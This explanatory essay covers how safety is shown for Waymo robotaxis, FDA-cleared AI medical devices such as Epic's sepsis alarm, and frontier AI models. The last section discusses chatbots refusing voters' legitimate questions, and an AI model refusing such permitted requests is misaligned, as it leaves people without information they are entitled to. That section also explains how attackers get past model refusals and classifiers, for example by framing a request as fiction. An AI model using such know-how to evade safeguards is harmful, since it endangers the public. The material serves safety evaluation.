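Teoh and colleagues call their method unsustainable because the number of incidents is growing with the fleets. A later analysis covering six more months involved nearly 50% more incidents. By Reyes's count, companies reported 1,434 crashes between June 2025 and July 2026, despite the higher reporting threshold, and Waymo's cars were in 1,200 of them. Companies black out parts of nearly all the descriptions, and sometimes the whole text. The study recommends that NHTSA mark the main report for each crash, define damage and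 injuries more precisely, and require monthly mileage for each location.

### Waymo's own comparison

Waymo has published a peer-reviewed study of its first 56.7 million driverless miles. It found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers would have had, 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*. Waymo uses the same methods for the updates on its website.

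In the latest of these, covering 271.3 million miles, Waymo's cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. This is 82% fewer, or about 183 crashes instead of 1,024. Crashes in which any vehicle's airbag opened were also down 82%, and crashes with a serious injury or death were down 95%.

The published percentages imply that Waymo counted three serious-injury crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. Its previous release, which covered 100 million fewer miles, also implies three. Adding that many miles without another such crash would be remarkable, but the count may still rise because Waymo includes a crash only after a police report confirms its severity, and marks the severity "unknown" until then.

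Both studies leave out freeways, where Waymo's cars drove little or not at all, but they match human drivers in different ways:

| | IIHS | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Place | The whole urban area around each city | The counties it serves, weighted towards the streets its cars use most |
| Unreported crashes | Removes Waymo crashes that a person would not have reported | Adds an estimate of the injury crashes that people don't report |
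| Time of day | No adjustment | No adjustment |

IIHS found 0.28 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 1.49 for human drivers. Both rates are less than half of those Waymo reported, but the 81% reduction is almost the same. This agreement is reassuring because one method removes minor crashes from one side and the other adds missing crashes to the other side. Even if Waymo's higher rate for itself is compared with the institute's lower rate for humans, Waymo's rate is 55% lower.

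The choice of benchmark matters more in San Francisco than in Phoenix or Los Angeles. Waymo puts the human rate in San Francisco at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while IIHS puts it at 1.27. Unreported crashes explain only a small part of the gap. If police hear about 68% of injury crashes, the IIHS figure rises to 1.87. In the other two cities, the same correction makes the two benchmarks nearly equal.

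Most of the remaining gap in San Francisco probably comes from geography. The institute's area includes Oakland and other places around the bay, while Waymo gives more weight to dense streets, where people crash more. Waymo's benchmark is probably more accurate for the streets its cars use, but with the institute's corrected figure, Waymo's advantage in the city would be 64% instead of 90%.

The two studies are not independent evidence, because both use the crash reports that companies send to NHTSA and the mileage that Waymo publishes, and because Teoh and Kidd have written a checklist for such studies with Waymo researchers. An error in the mileage would affect both results, although Waymo would have to overstate its mileage threefold to explain the whole difference in the IIHS study.

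Another easy mistake is to compare a rate of crashed vehicles with a rate of crashes. When two human drivers collide, police record one crash but two crashed vehicles. Waymo counts its own vehicles, so theQright comparison is the human rate per vehicle. Nationally, human drivers had 3.3 crashed vehicles and 1.9 crashes per million miles in 2022. Using the lower number would overstate Waymo's crash rate relative to human drivers by about 70%.

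### Objections to the comparison

Robotaxis often drive empty, so there are fewer people in them to injure. Of the 64 driverless Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved an empty car. Six of those 31 may have injured someone, compared with 15 of the 33 crashes with people in the car. If the same share of empty-car crashes had caused possible injuries, the total would have been about 40% higher, and Waymo's advantage would have fallen from 81% to about 74%. Waymo replies that airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes fell by as much as injuries did.

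Even with fewer injuries per mile, robotaxis could increase total injuries if they add a lot of traffic. Waymo responds that, at its present crash rates, total traffic would have to grow by over 80% to cancel the benefit. That figure is, if anything, too low, because the extra robotaxi miles would also have the lower crash rate. A full answer would also have to account for what people would otherwise have done, such as taking a bus.

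Critics also say that average human drivers are too low a standard, because some of them are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues consider whether robotaxis are safer than good drivers a legitimate but separate question. However, nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so their crash rate can't be calculated. The nearest substitute is a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, which looked at insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models, which have better safety equipment. The comparison with recent models accounts for the age of the cars, but it still includes drunk drivers.

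Some analysts point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). Both studies compare them with people driving in roughly the same places, so this doesn't make the comparison unfair, but the results don't show how safe the cars would be on unmapped roads. The missing adjustment for time of day may make Waymo's cars look less safe than they are, since people crash more late at night and 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human ones.

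Finally, other drivers may run into robotaxis because the cars brake unexpectedly. The data offer some support for this worry: there is no sign that robotaxis are hit more often than human drivers, but they have improved least on crashes that depend on the driver behind. In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars were rear-ended 40% less often than human drivers, but this reduction was smaller than for most other crashes and could be due to chance. In Waymo's latest data, front-to-rear crashes make up almost half of all injury crashes and are down by 48%, compared with 96% for crashes at intersections.

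### Operators that don't publish their mileage

IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) states that only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. Teoh and colleagues add that other companies release no figures or very limited ones. NHTSA publishes crash data for the robotaxis of Tesla and Amazon's Zoox but not their mileage, so as of July 2026 nobody outside those companies could calculate a comparable crash rate for them.

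Zoox's cars had ten possibly reportable crashes in the IIHS data, none of them recorded as driverless. If those cars drove 2.5 million miles, they crashed about as often as people do. If they drove 10 million, they crashed a quarter as often. (Even then, the rate would describe a car with a human ready to take over, and would be weak evidence about the car on its own.)

The share of a company's incidents that were serious is also a misleading measure of its safety. The institute judged 35% of incidents with cars from Cruise, which General Motors owned, to be possibly reportable, compared with 18% of Waymo's. Cruise might have had more serious crashes per mile, or Waymo might have had more minor incidents, and either could produce this difference.

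### Rare events and the Cruise crash

In October 2023, a vehicle hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car then dragged her, probably injuring her further. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road that month, and it later settled with NHTSA over its failure to report the crash fully.

In a table of crash rates, this would count the same as any other crash with a pedestrian, but the car's behavior after the first impact made it worse. A car can be very good at avoiding collisions and still have no safe response when someone is lying underneath it. Such cases are so rare that a fleet could drive tens of millions of miles before encountering one. Engineers could find the problem much sooner with a hazard analysis, by asking when it would be unsafe for the car to move off after a collision.

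The incomplete report is a problem for the statistics too, because every robotaxi crash rate relies on companies to describe their own crashes honestly. NHTSA can punish a company that leaves something out, and Waymo argues that its cars' sensors and the strict reporting rules make it highly unlikely that an injury crash goes unreported. This is plausible for crashes that involve an ambulance or the police, but harder to check when, for example, a cyclist falls, gets up and rides away.

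### School buses

In a letter to Waymo, Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, cited 19 documented incidents in Austin in which its cars illegally passed stopped school buses. She asked whether the company had fixed the software and whether it planned a recall. Waymo recalled the software in December 2025, according to Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 Incident Tracker*. Such a recall can consist of a software update and a formal notice to the regulator, without a trip to a garage.

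Waymo's crash record in Austin did not reflect its cars' passing of stopped buses. By the end of 2025, its cars there had been in about seven injury crashes, 80% fewer than the human benchmark. Passing a stopped bus without hitting anyone is at most a near miss, which the federal crash reports don't count.

Nineteen incidents don't give a failure rate either, because they don't show how often the cars encountered a stopped bus. The failure rate per stopped bus would be more useful to a parent in Austin than the crash rate per mile, and Waymo could probably calculate it from its own recordings.

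In January 2026 a Waymo hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. NHTSA opened an investigation covering an estimated 3,067 vehicles, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is also investigating. Waymo said its car had braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before contact, and that a fully attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 (quoted in School Transportation News, *Investigation into Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continues Following Latest Collision with Student*).

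If this is right, the car reduced the energy of the impact by more than four-fifths. But Waymo compared the car with an imagined driver "in this same situation", presumably travelling at the same speed. A careful person might have been driving more slowly outside a school, so the comparison is evidence about the car's braking but not about whether 17 miles per hour was a sensible speed.

### New cities and new software

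Waymo's advantage varies between cities. It has 90% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark in San Francisco, but 65% fewer in Los Angeles. In Austin, the IIHS result was inconclusive, but Waymo now has 84% fewer over 21 million miles, and its first 8.6 million miles in Atlanta look similar. These results make it more likely that Waymo will also outperform the human benchmark in the next city. But none of the five cities has much snow, and the published rates exclude freeways, so claims about safety in snowy cities or on freeways would need separate evidence, or an argument for why the existing evidence applies.

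The published rates also combine all versions of the software. Waymo says that dividing the miles by version would leave too few for reliable statistics, and that recent driving dominates the total. The 100 million miles added in the latest data release include about 61 injury crashes, or 0.6 per million miles, compared with 0.7 before. Recent versions therefore seem to be at least as good on average as older ones.

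Crash counts would not reveal a bad update quickly. In early 2026 Waymo's fleet drove a little under 4 million miles a week, and at its usual rate it would be in two or three injury crashes a week. If an update doubled the rate, there would be about five. But about one normal week in nine has five or more, so Waymo would need several weeks of data to be confident that something had changed. Detecting a rise in serious-injury crashes would take longer, because even an update that made the cars as dangerous as human drivers would cause less than one a week.

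### What Waymo's safety case adds

A company that waits for crashes to find out whether a software update is safe is testing it on its passengers and other road users. Waymo therefore decides whether to release software based on a safety case, and uses crash data afterwards to check whether its process works. It says that having fewer crashes than human drivers does not establish that its cars are safe enough.

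The safety case has to show an "absence of unreasonable risk". Waymo divides this risk into hazards from the vehicle's hardware, from its driving behaviour and from the way the company runs the service. It sets criteria for each, tests every new version against them, and has the process independently reviewed. One test compares the software with a model of a sober, attentive driver, which is a stricter standard than the average driver.

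Simulations can also provide evidence about deaths before robotaxis have driven enough miles to measure the death rate. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of one of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The first result is less impressive than it sounds, because many fatal crashes start with speeding or drunk driving, and the software is designed to do neither. Reconstructing human crashes also can't reveal new kinds of crash that only a robotaxi would cause, like the one with the Cruise car.

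The safety case is most useful for behaviour that the crash rate can't measure. For example, engineers can write a requirement to stop for school buses, stage hundreds of encounters with them and refuse to release any version that fails. Waymo's public summary doesn't give its numerical criteria, so outsiders can't tell whether Waymo had such a requirement before the incidents in Austin. Either it didn't or its tests missed the problem, and regulators learned about this gap in the safety case from incidents on public roads.

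Waymo argues that each good set of crash data increases confidence in the process, and so in the cars' safety in the next city. This is the same kind of argument as the one from the airliner record, but with a much shorter history. By the earlier formula for a run of successful projects, five successful cities leave a one in seven chance that the sixth will fall short. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, since Waymo already knows a lot about the software it would be using there, but it could be too optimistic if the sixth city is harder to drive in, as Minneapolis is in winter. Waymo can reduce the doubt by starting with a few supervised cars, but someone still has to decide how many good miles are enough before removing the supervisors.

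## Evidence behind authorised medical AI devices

Hospitals use AI to look for tumours on scans, measure how well a heart pumps and predict which patients will get worse. In the United States, a company usually needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell such a device. Golshani and Joseph (2026), in *Three Decades of Food and Drug Administration Authorizations*, counted 1,430 authorisations by the end of 2025, 331 of them that year. A medical AI device can go on sale without a record of ordinary use, such as the one behind Waymo's crash rates, if its maker shows that it resembles a device already on the market.

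### An argument from similarity

This route, 510(k) clearance, takes its name from a section of US law. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, found that 877 of 903 AI devices had taken it. The maker picks an earlier device, the predicate, and has to show that its own device is "substantially equivalent". As FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014) explains the test, the argument goes roughly like this:

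1. The predicate is reasonably safe and effective.
2. The new device has the same intended use.
3. The new device uses the same technology. If it doesn't, the differences raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness, and data show that it is as safe and effective as a device already on the market.
4. Therefore the new device is reasonably safe and effective.

For the first premise, the FDA relies partly on its own earlier decision about the predicate. The riskiest devices usually need premarket approval, which requires their makers to show safety and effectiveness without relying on a predicate, but only 2 of the 903 AI devices went through that process.

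The third premise leaves a lot to judgement. A congressional committee wrote in 1976 that "substantially equivalent" should cover more than identical devices, but not every device with the same purpose, according to FDA's *Premarket Notification Review Program*. The FDA expects more evidence as the differences between the devices grow, but the law allows it to request only the minimum it needs to decide whether they are equivalent, which may or may not include a clinical study.

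The argument for equivalence works well for something like a thermometer, because two thermometers with the same sensor and casing will probably give the same readings. It is weaker for a learned model. Two programs with the same purpose, type of neural network and kind of input can still miss disease in different patients because their makers trained them on different scans. If one maker used scans from twenty hospitals and the other used scans from one, comparing the designs would not show how much this difference matters. The argument therefore depends on performance data, which support equivalence only for patients and equipment like those in the test.

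Small differences between a device and its predicate can also add up, because the predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with an older device. Suppose a maker tests a device on 300 patients with a disease, and it detects 90% of them. Its true sensitivity, the share of people with the disease that it detects, could be anywhere from 86% to 93%. A test of this size could easily fail to show that a new device is 2 percentage points less sensitive than its predicate. If five successive devices each lost 2 points, sensitivity would fall from 90% to 80%, and the last device would miss twice as many patients as the original. Windecker and colleagues add that a device can serve as a predicate even after its maker has voluntarily recalled it.

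### What the clinical studies measured

Windecker and colleagues read the FDA's public information on all 903 AI devices listed by the end of August 2024. A clinical performance study was available for 505 of them. For another 218, the documents stated that no such study had been done, and for the remaining 180 they didn't mention whether one had.

The public information gave no design for 259 of the 505 studies. Of the rest, 193 were retrospective, meaning researchers ran the device on existing records. Another 41 were prospective but not randomised, and 12 were randomised trials. Only 183 of the 505 devices had a published sensitivity, and fewer than a third had separate results for men and women. The FDA may have seen more than it published, but a hospital choosing a device has only the public documents and whatever the maker will share.

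Even an accurate device may not help patients. A program that finds tumours can improve a patient's health only if the radiologist would otherwise have missed the tumour, the radiologist acts on the result, and earlier treatment helps. Researchers can measure the program's accuracy, its effect on clinicians' decisions or its effect on patients, and good results on one measure don't guarantee good results on the next.

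Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for registered trials of every AI device authorised by 5 December 2025. They found trials for 34 of the 1,357 devices and sorted them by main outcome:

| Main outcome | Example for a sepsis alarm | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, or another indirect measure | Does it sound for patients who have sepsis? | 28 |
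| The process of care | Does it save staff time? | 3 |
| Patients' health | Do fewer patients die? | 3 |

The count of three is probably too low. Abulibdeh and colleagues found registered trials mainly through links in the FDA's summaries, could not open all of those summaries, and did not search systematically for unregistered studies. Windecker's team had found prospective studies for 53 devices on a shorter, older list, so the set of 34 trials is clearly incomplete. Still, the true number would have to be many times higher than three for tests of patients' health to be common.

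### The Epic sepsis model

A sepsis alarm used in hundreds of American hospitals shows how far a developer's figures can differ from those measured at a new hospital, though it isn't a test of the FDA's review. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells software for patient records, released the model behind the alarm in 2018. It calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes.

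Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them, so its sensitivity was 33%. It raised an alert in 6,971 stays, but in about 6,100 of those the patient didn't have sepsis.

The model also rarely alerted doctors to sepsis they had not already acted on. Only 183 of the patients it flagged, or 1 in 38, had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time.

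Epic had reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction tool, while the Michigan researchers found 0.63. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it, so guessing would give 0.5. Epic and the researchers defined sepsis differently. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that measure by recognising patients whose doctors already suspect sepsis. The researchers used a clinical definition and excluded scores produced after clinicians had intervened. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition of sepsis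 was not the one that matters to patients.

Epic released a second version in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) studied it in live use at four American health systems, over 227,091 hospital visits. The AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with or better than Epic's own figures, and the new version outperformed the old one at every site.

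The researchers compared the sites by setting the alarm at each one to detect 60% of sepsis cases. Between 74% and 87% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. Over a 12-hour window, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each real case. Detecting 60% of cases required an alarm threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss far more cases than it expected.

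The 60% sensitivity also leaves out patients whom the model could not score reliably. In the first hour of care, the model needs a blood count, and the study excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a count. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If they are counted as missed, the alarm's sensitivity there falls to about 42%.

Wong and colleagues point out that the alarm may have affected their measure of its accuracy. They counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt clinicians to order both. The recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the new version arrived, which suggests the effect was small. The study did not measure whether fewer patients died. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old one.

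### What recalls can show

When a maker finds a fault in a device it has sold, it may recall the device, which can mean correcting it or removing it from use. Two studies have looked at whether devices with less clinical evidence are recalled more often.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Sixty of the devices had been recalled, in 182 recall events. Of these events, 109 were for diagnostic or measurement errors, and 79 happened within a year of clearance. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7) and 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies.

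Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, used the same 903 devices as Windecker's team and modelled the time from authorisation to recall. Makers had recalled 43 of the devices:

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Not specified | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

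The gap shrank once Ren and colleagues allowed for other differences between the devices. At any given time, a device with missing study information was 1.39 times as likely to face a recall as one with a study. The 95% interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are also compatible with no difference, or even with a slightly lower risk. The paper nevertheless presents this as a finding, because it required only an 80% probability that the risk was higher. (Part of the shrinkage comes from the statistical method, which pulls weak associations towards zero.)

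Tinglong Dai, senior author on Lee's study, told MedTech Dive that the lack of required clinical studies was "one of the most important drivers of the recalls". Neither study can show whether that is true. Devices that combine software with hardware have more parts that can fail, and their makers recalled 12.1% of them, compared with 2.1% of software-only devices. Lee's analysis did not adjust for this difference. If 10% of the devices with a clinical study contained hardware, and 50% of those without one did, the recall rates would be about 3% and 7% even if studies had no effect, which is close to the real figures. Companies that pay for clinical studies may also be more careful in other ways, and a clinical study might not have caught faults such as an overheating part.

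The result for public companies has a similar problem. These companies accounted for 98.7% of the recalled units, so they may sell far more of each device, which gives faults more chances to appear. Lee and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that investors may push these companies to launch too early.

The 6.3% in Lee's study is the share of products with at least one recall. It isn't a failure rate, because it doesn't show how many patients the devices examined or how many they misdiagnosed. If two companies sell programs that each miss 1 tumour in 20, and only one checks its program's results after sale, that company is more likely to issue a recall. A program that misses 1 tumour in 10 may never be recalled if its documents state a sensitivity of 90%, because it is working as described.

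Even the number of recalls depends on how they are counted. When one recall covered several devices, Lee's team counted it once for each device. They left out software updates that the maker did not label as recalls. The two studies found 60 and 43 recalled devices on nearly identical lists.

### The case for authorising devices early

Many AI devices do modest jobs. For example, if a program outlines the heart on a scan and a radiologist corrects the outline before using it, a bad outline mostly wastes time, and a trial that counted deaths would be excessive. Shapiro, in *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*, defends the 510(k) standard as the right one for most medical devices. About 98% of all devices that need review before sale are held to this standard, so AI devices are not getting special treatment.

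Delay can harm patients too. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that poorly calibrated rules could keep useful tools from patients. The Chamber represents companies that sell these tools, but the concern is reasonable. Abulibdeh and colleagues, who want much stricter requirements, acknowledge that the version of a tool tested in a trial may be obsolete by the time the trial ends.

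Trials that measure patients' health also have to be very large. About 10% of the sepsis patients in the four-site Epic study died in hospital. A randomised trial would need about 27,000 sepsis patients, nearly four times as many as that study found, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 10% to 9%. Abulibdeh and colleagues propose outcome trials with at least 2,000 patients. A sepsis trial of that size would reliably detect only a much larger fall, to about 6.5%.

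These arguments are strongest when a clinician can check each result. They are weaker for a sepsis alarm, because staff have no result to check when the alarm stays silent, and they may take the silence to mean that the patient does not have sepsis. In such cases, evidence about how clinicians behave with the device matters as much as evidence about its accuracy.

Authorising a device on limited evidence also makes more sense if someone collects better evidence afterwards. Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that lapse unless the maker supplies confirming data, and Dai has proposed a five-year limit. This would resemble the gradual expansion of a vehicle fleet, where each period of use has to be justified by safe use in the one before. At present, makers have little reason to run a large trial after clearance, because it could only jeopardise a product they can already sell.

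### What the FDA asks about performance in use

Manufacturers have to report adverse events to the FDA, and doctors and patients can report them voluntarily. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE. Like other incident records, it is likely to omit harms that are hard to notice, such as a missed tumour.

Ren and colleagues searched MAUDE and the safety notices published by regulators in 18 European countries. They found nothing in either source for 826 of the 903 devices, including 22 of the 43 recalled devices. They searched by device and manufacturer name, so they may have missed some reports, but about half the recalls seem to have come without any warning from public reports.

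The FDA can demand more for particular types of device. Its 510(k) guidance lists patient registries and surveillance after sale among the special controls it can impose on medium-risk devices. The FDA also accepts plans in which a maker describes future changes to a model and how it will test them. These plans cover updates, but a model can also start to perform worse without being updated, for example when a hospital replaces its scanners or starts treating older patients.

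More general monitoring is still at an early stage. *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, December 2026) reported over 1,600 authorised AI devices and no central mechanism for tracking how they perform in use. The FDA has now awarded ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, a contract to develop one. In August, the FDA (2026) had asked how to evaluate generative AI medical devices before sale and monitor them afterwards. It received more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Guidance on AI is among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). None of this yet gives hospitals a published error rate for the devices they use.

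A hospital can measure a program's error rate itself, but only slowly. To estimate a sensitivity of around 90% to within 5 percentage points, it needs about 140 patients who have the disease. If 1 scan in 200 shows a cancer, that means about 28,000 scans, and someone has to find out which of the patients the program cleared had cancer. A small hospital might need years. A national system could get an answer much sooner by pooling results from many hospitals, but it would also have to report each hospital's results separately where it could, since the program might do badly at one hospital even if the average is good.

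## Safety cases and evaluations for general-purpose AI models

The developer of a general-purpose AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, often has no definition of an error, whereas a hospital checking a cancer-detection program knows what counts as a miss. People use the same general-purpose model to write software, plan holidays and ask about chemicals, and no specification gives the right answer to every request.

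### Why a failure rate is hard to define

The truck's miss rate depended on which inputs its detector failed on and how often those inputs occurred. Both are hard to establish for a chatbot.

Whether an answer is a failure can depend on who receives it. The same explanation of a software flaw helps an engineer patch a server and a criminal break into one. Refusing to answer can also be a failure. A chatbot that refuses to tell a voter the registration deadline avoids misleading them but leaves them without the information they asked for. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots on questions that voters ask. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that the chatbots refused, returned an error or gave no answer to 32% of voting questions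 in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

The mix of requests can also change quickly. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that in one week, 0.51% of US conversations in Claude's consumer app were about elections or voting. The share was over 5% on Election Day, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). If Claude makes more mistakes about voting than about other subjects, its average error rate rose that day without any change to the model.

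The model may also change. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many companies build products on another company's model, which the supplier can update without telling them. Such a company can't be sure its customers are using the model it tested.

Some users look for failures. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous instructions in 1 of every 1,000 attempts to trick it. Someone who makes 1,000 different attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and can then tell others what worked. A failure rate averaged over all conversations doesn't show this risk, because most people never try to trick the chatbot.

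Other failures are too rare to measure in testing and too severe to wait for in use. Suppose a model would help somebody carry out a mass poisoning once in 10 billion conversations. By the $3/p$ rule, testers would need 30 billion harmless conversations to rule out a rate this high with 95% confidence. A service with 100 million conversations a day would have one such conversation every 100 days on average. For harms like this, developers rely mainly on engineering arguments that the model isn't able to help or that safeguards stop it from helping.

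### The argument that the model lacks the ability

In *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), Goemans and colleagues set out an argument of this type for cyberattacks. Simplified, it goes like this:

1. The developer has identified the ways in which the model could contribute to serious cyberattacks.
2. Each of these would require the model to perform certain tasks.
3. The developer's test tasks are no harder than the real ones.
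4. The model fails the test tasks, even when testers do their best to make it succeed.
5. It will not become much more capable while it is in use.
6. Therefore releasing the model does not create an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks.

As in any hazard analysis, the list of dangers includes only those that somebody thought of. Analysts might consider a novice who wants a virus and an expert who wants to work faster, but overlook a gang that wants a different fraudulent email for each of a million people. Feakins and colleagues also criticise the template for attaching evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, without an argument for why that evidence is enough.

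Linking dangers to tasks is hard because a model can be useful to an attacker without completing the attack. Suppose an exercise has ten steps, and the model gets each one right 70% of the time. It completes the whole exercise in fewer than 3% of attempts, but for a skilled person who can correct its mistakes, it does seven of the ten steps on average.

A common test has the model break into a practice computer and find a hidden piece of text. Failure suggests that the model couldn't break into a bank, but doesn't rule it out, because models have uneven abilities. A model that is bad at puzzles may be very good at searching a million lines of code for a familiar type of mistake, which may be all an attacker needs.

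A model's failure at a harmful task is weak evidence that it can't do the task if testers wrote poor instructions, gave it too little time or left out a tool. A model that has learned to refuse harmful tasks can look the same as one that can't do them, so testers need a version that doesn't refuse. Too few attempts can also hide an ability. If a model succeeds on average once in 200 attempts and testers allow it ten, there is a 95% chance that they never see it succeed. An attacker who makes 1,000 attempts is 99% likely to succeed at least once.

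Developers have the least control over the premise about future capability. After release, other people write software that lets the model run programs, search the web or work in a team with copies of itself. Some customers can also train it further. A developer can leave a margin by requiring the model to fail at tasks well below the dangerous level of difficulty. This helps if later tools improve the model gradually, but a single new tool might raise it several levels at once.

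Even a sound inability argument no longer holds once a model passes the tests for the dangerous ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) states that the Astra model meets the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With suitable tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore can't cite a lack of this ability as evidence that Astra is safe.

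OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks of such a model, before release and during development. OpenAI decides what is sufficient. An internal group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

### The argument that safeguards block misuse

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests. Many also use classifiers, separate models that check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could argue from such safeguards to a level of risk. The developer hires people to try to get past them, measures how much effort this takes, and estimates how many real attackers would give up first. The argument has roughly these steps:

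1. The safeguards work in the product that people use.
2. Skilled testers need a lot of time to get past them.
3. Real attackers are no better at it than the testers.
4. Most attackers will therefore give up, or the developer will ban them before they succeed.
5. When someone finds a way through, the developer notices and closes it quickly.

Measuring the effort testers need to get past a classifier is more useful here than measuring the share of requests it blocks. Even if the classifier blocks 99% of the dangerous requests in a test set, an attacker will look for the kind it doesn't block.

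The argument can depend on how quickly the developer responds when someone publishes a way past the safeguards. Suppose 2,000 people a year want the model's help with an attack, and 1 in 100 are persistent enough to get past the safeguards on their own, so 20 succeed each year. Then someone publishes a method that works for everybody. If the developer blocks it after three days, about 16 more people will have used it, compared with more than 1,800 if blocking it takes eleven months.

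According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) on the security blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that a gap in its classifiers had gone unnoticed for eleven months. Anthropic then retroactively raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though it still considered the risk low. I think this is evidence about step 1, because a safety case can describe a well-designed classifier while some traffic never passes through it. Only a check on the running product would reveal this.

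The skill of real attackers is also hard to estimate. Testers have limited hours and may know the product well, while a government's hackers could spend months. Groups of hobbyists share methods for free.

Several layers of protection don't necessarily solve the problem, because they may fail together. If an attacker disguises a request as a scene from a novel, both the model and the classifier may treat it as fiction. Multiplying the failure rates of the two layers would then underestimate the risk, as it did for the truck's camera and laser.

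Developers can reduce the number of potential attackers instead. OpenAI, for example, gives the strongest cyber and life-science capabilities only to defenders and researchers it has vetted. The case for safety then also depends on how well it vets them.

### The dispute over developers' safety cases

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) recommends safety cases for both companies' own decisions and regulation. A safety case requires a developer to explain how its test scores support the claim that a system is safe, instead of leaving readers to assume that they do.

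Feakins and colleagues think that much of this work has borrowed the term "safety case" from safety engineering without adopting its methods. They compare a model with an aircraft engine. Engineers test engines with bird strikes, but passengers are safe mainly because of decisions made throughout the design. They argue that the typical safety case for an AI model is that the developer looked for dangerous behaviour just before release and didn't find any. They accept that proponents mean to learn from aviation and nuclear power. But if none of those industries' methods carry over, their success is no reason to use safety cases for AI.

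Starting the argument late also rules out some solutions. A developer can remove texts about weapons from the data before training, but afterwards can only try to suppress what the model learned from them. Feakins and colleagues would start with a list of hazards and record what the developer did about each one during development, at release and afterwards. For biological weapons, the record might show that the data was too large to clean completely, and that the developer trained the model to refuse, then added further training because refusals are unreliable. Someone would then have to accept responsibility for the remaining risk.

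The proponents have partial answers. Buhl and colleagues discuss steps throughout a system's life, and Clymer and colleagues have said that their earlier framework could be adapted to decisions about whether to continue training. Lee, Zhu and colleagues give a deeper reason for the emphasis on testing, which is that developers discover a model's abilities after training it. Nobody can calculate from a training plan whether a model will be able to find flaws in a web browser, the way an engineer can calculate what a thicker fan blade will do.

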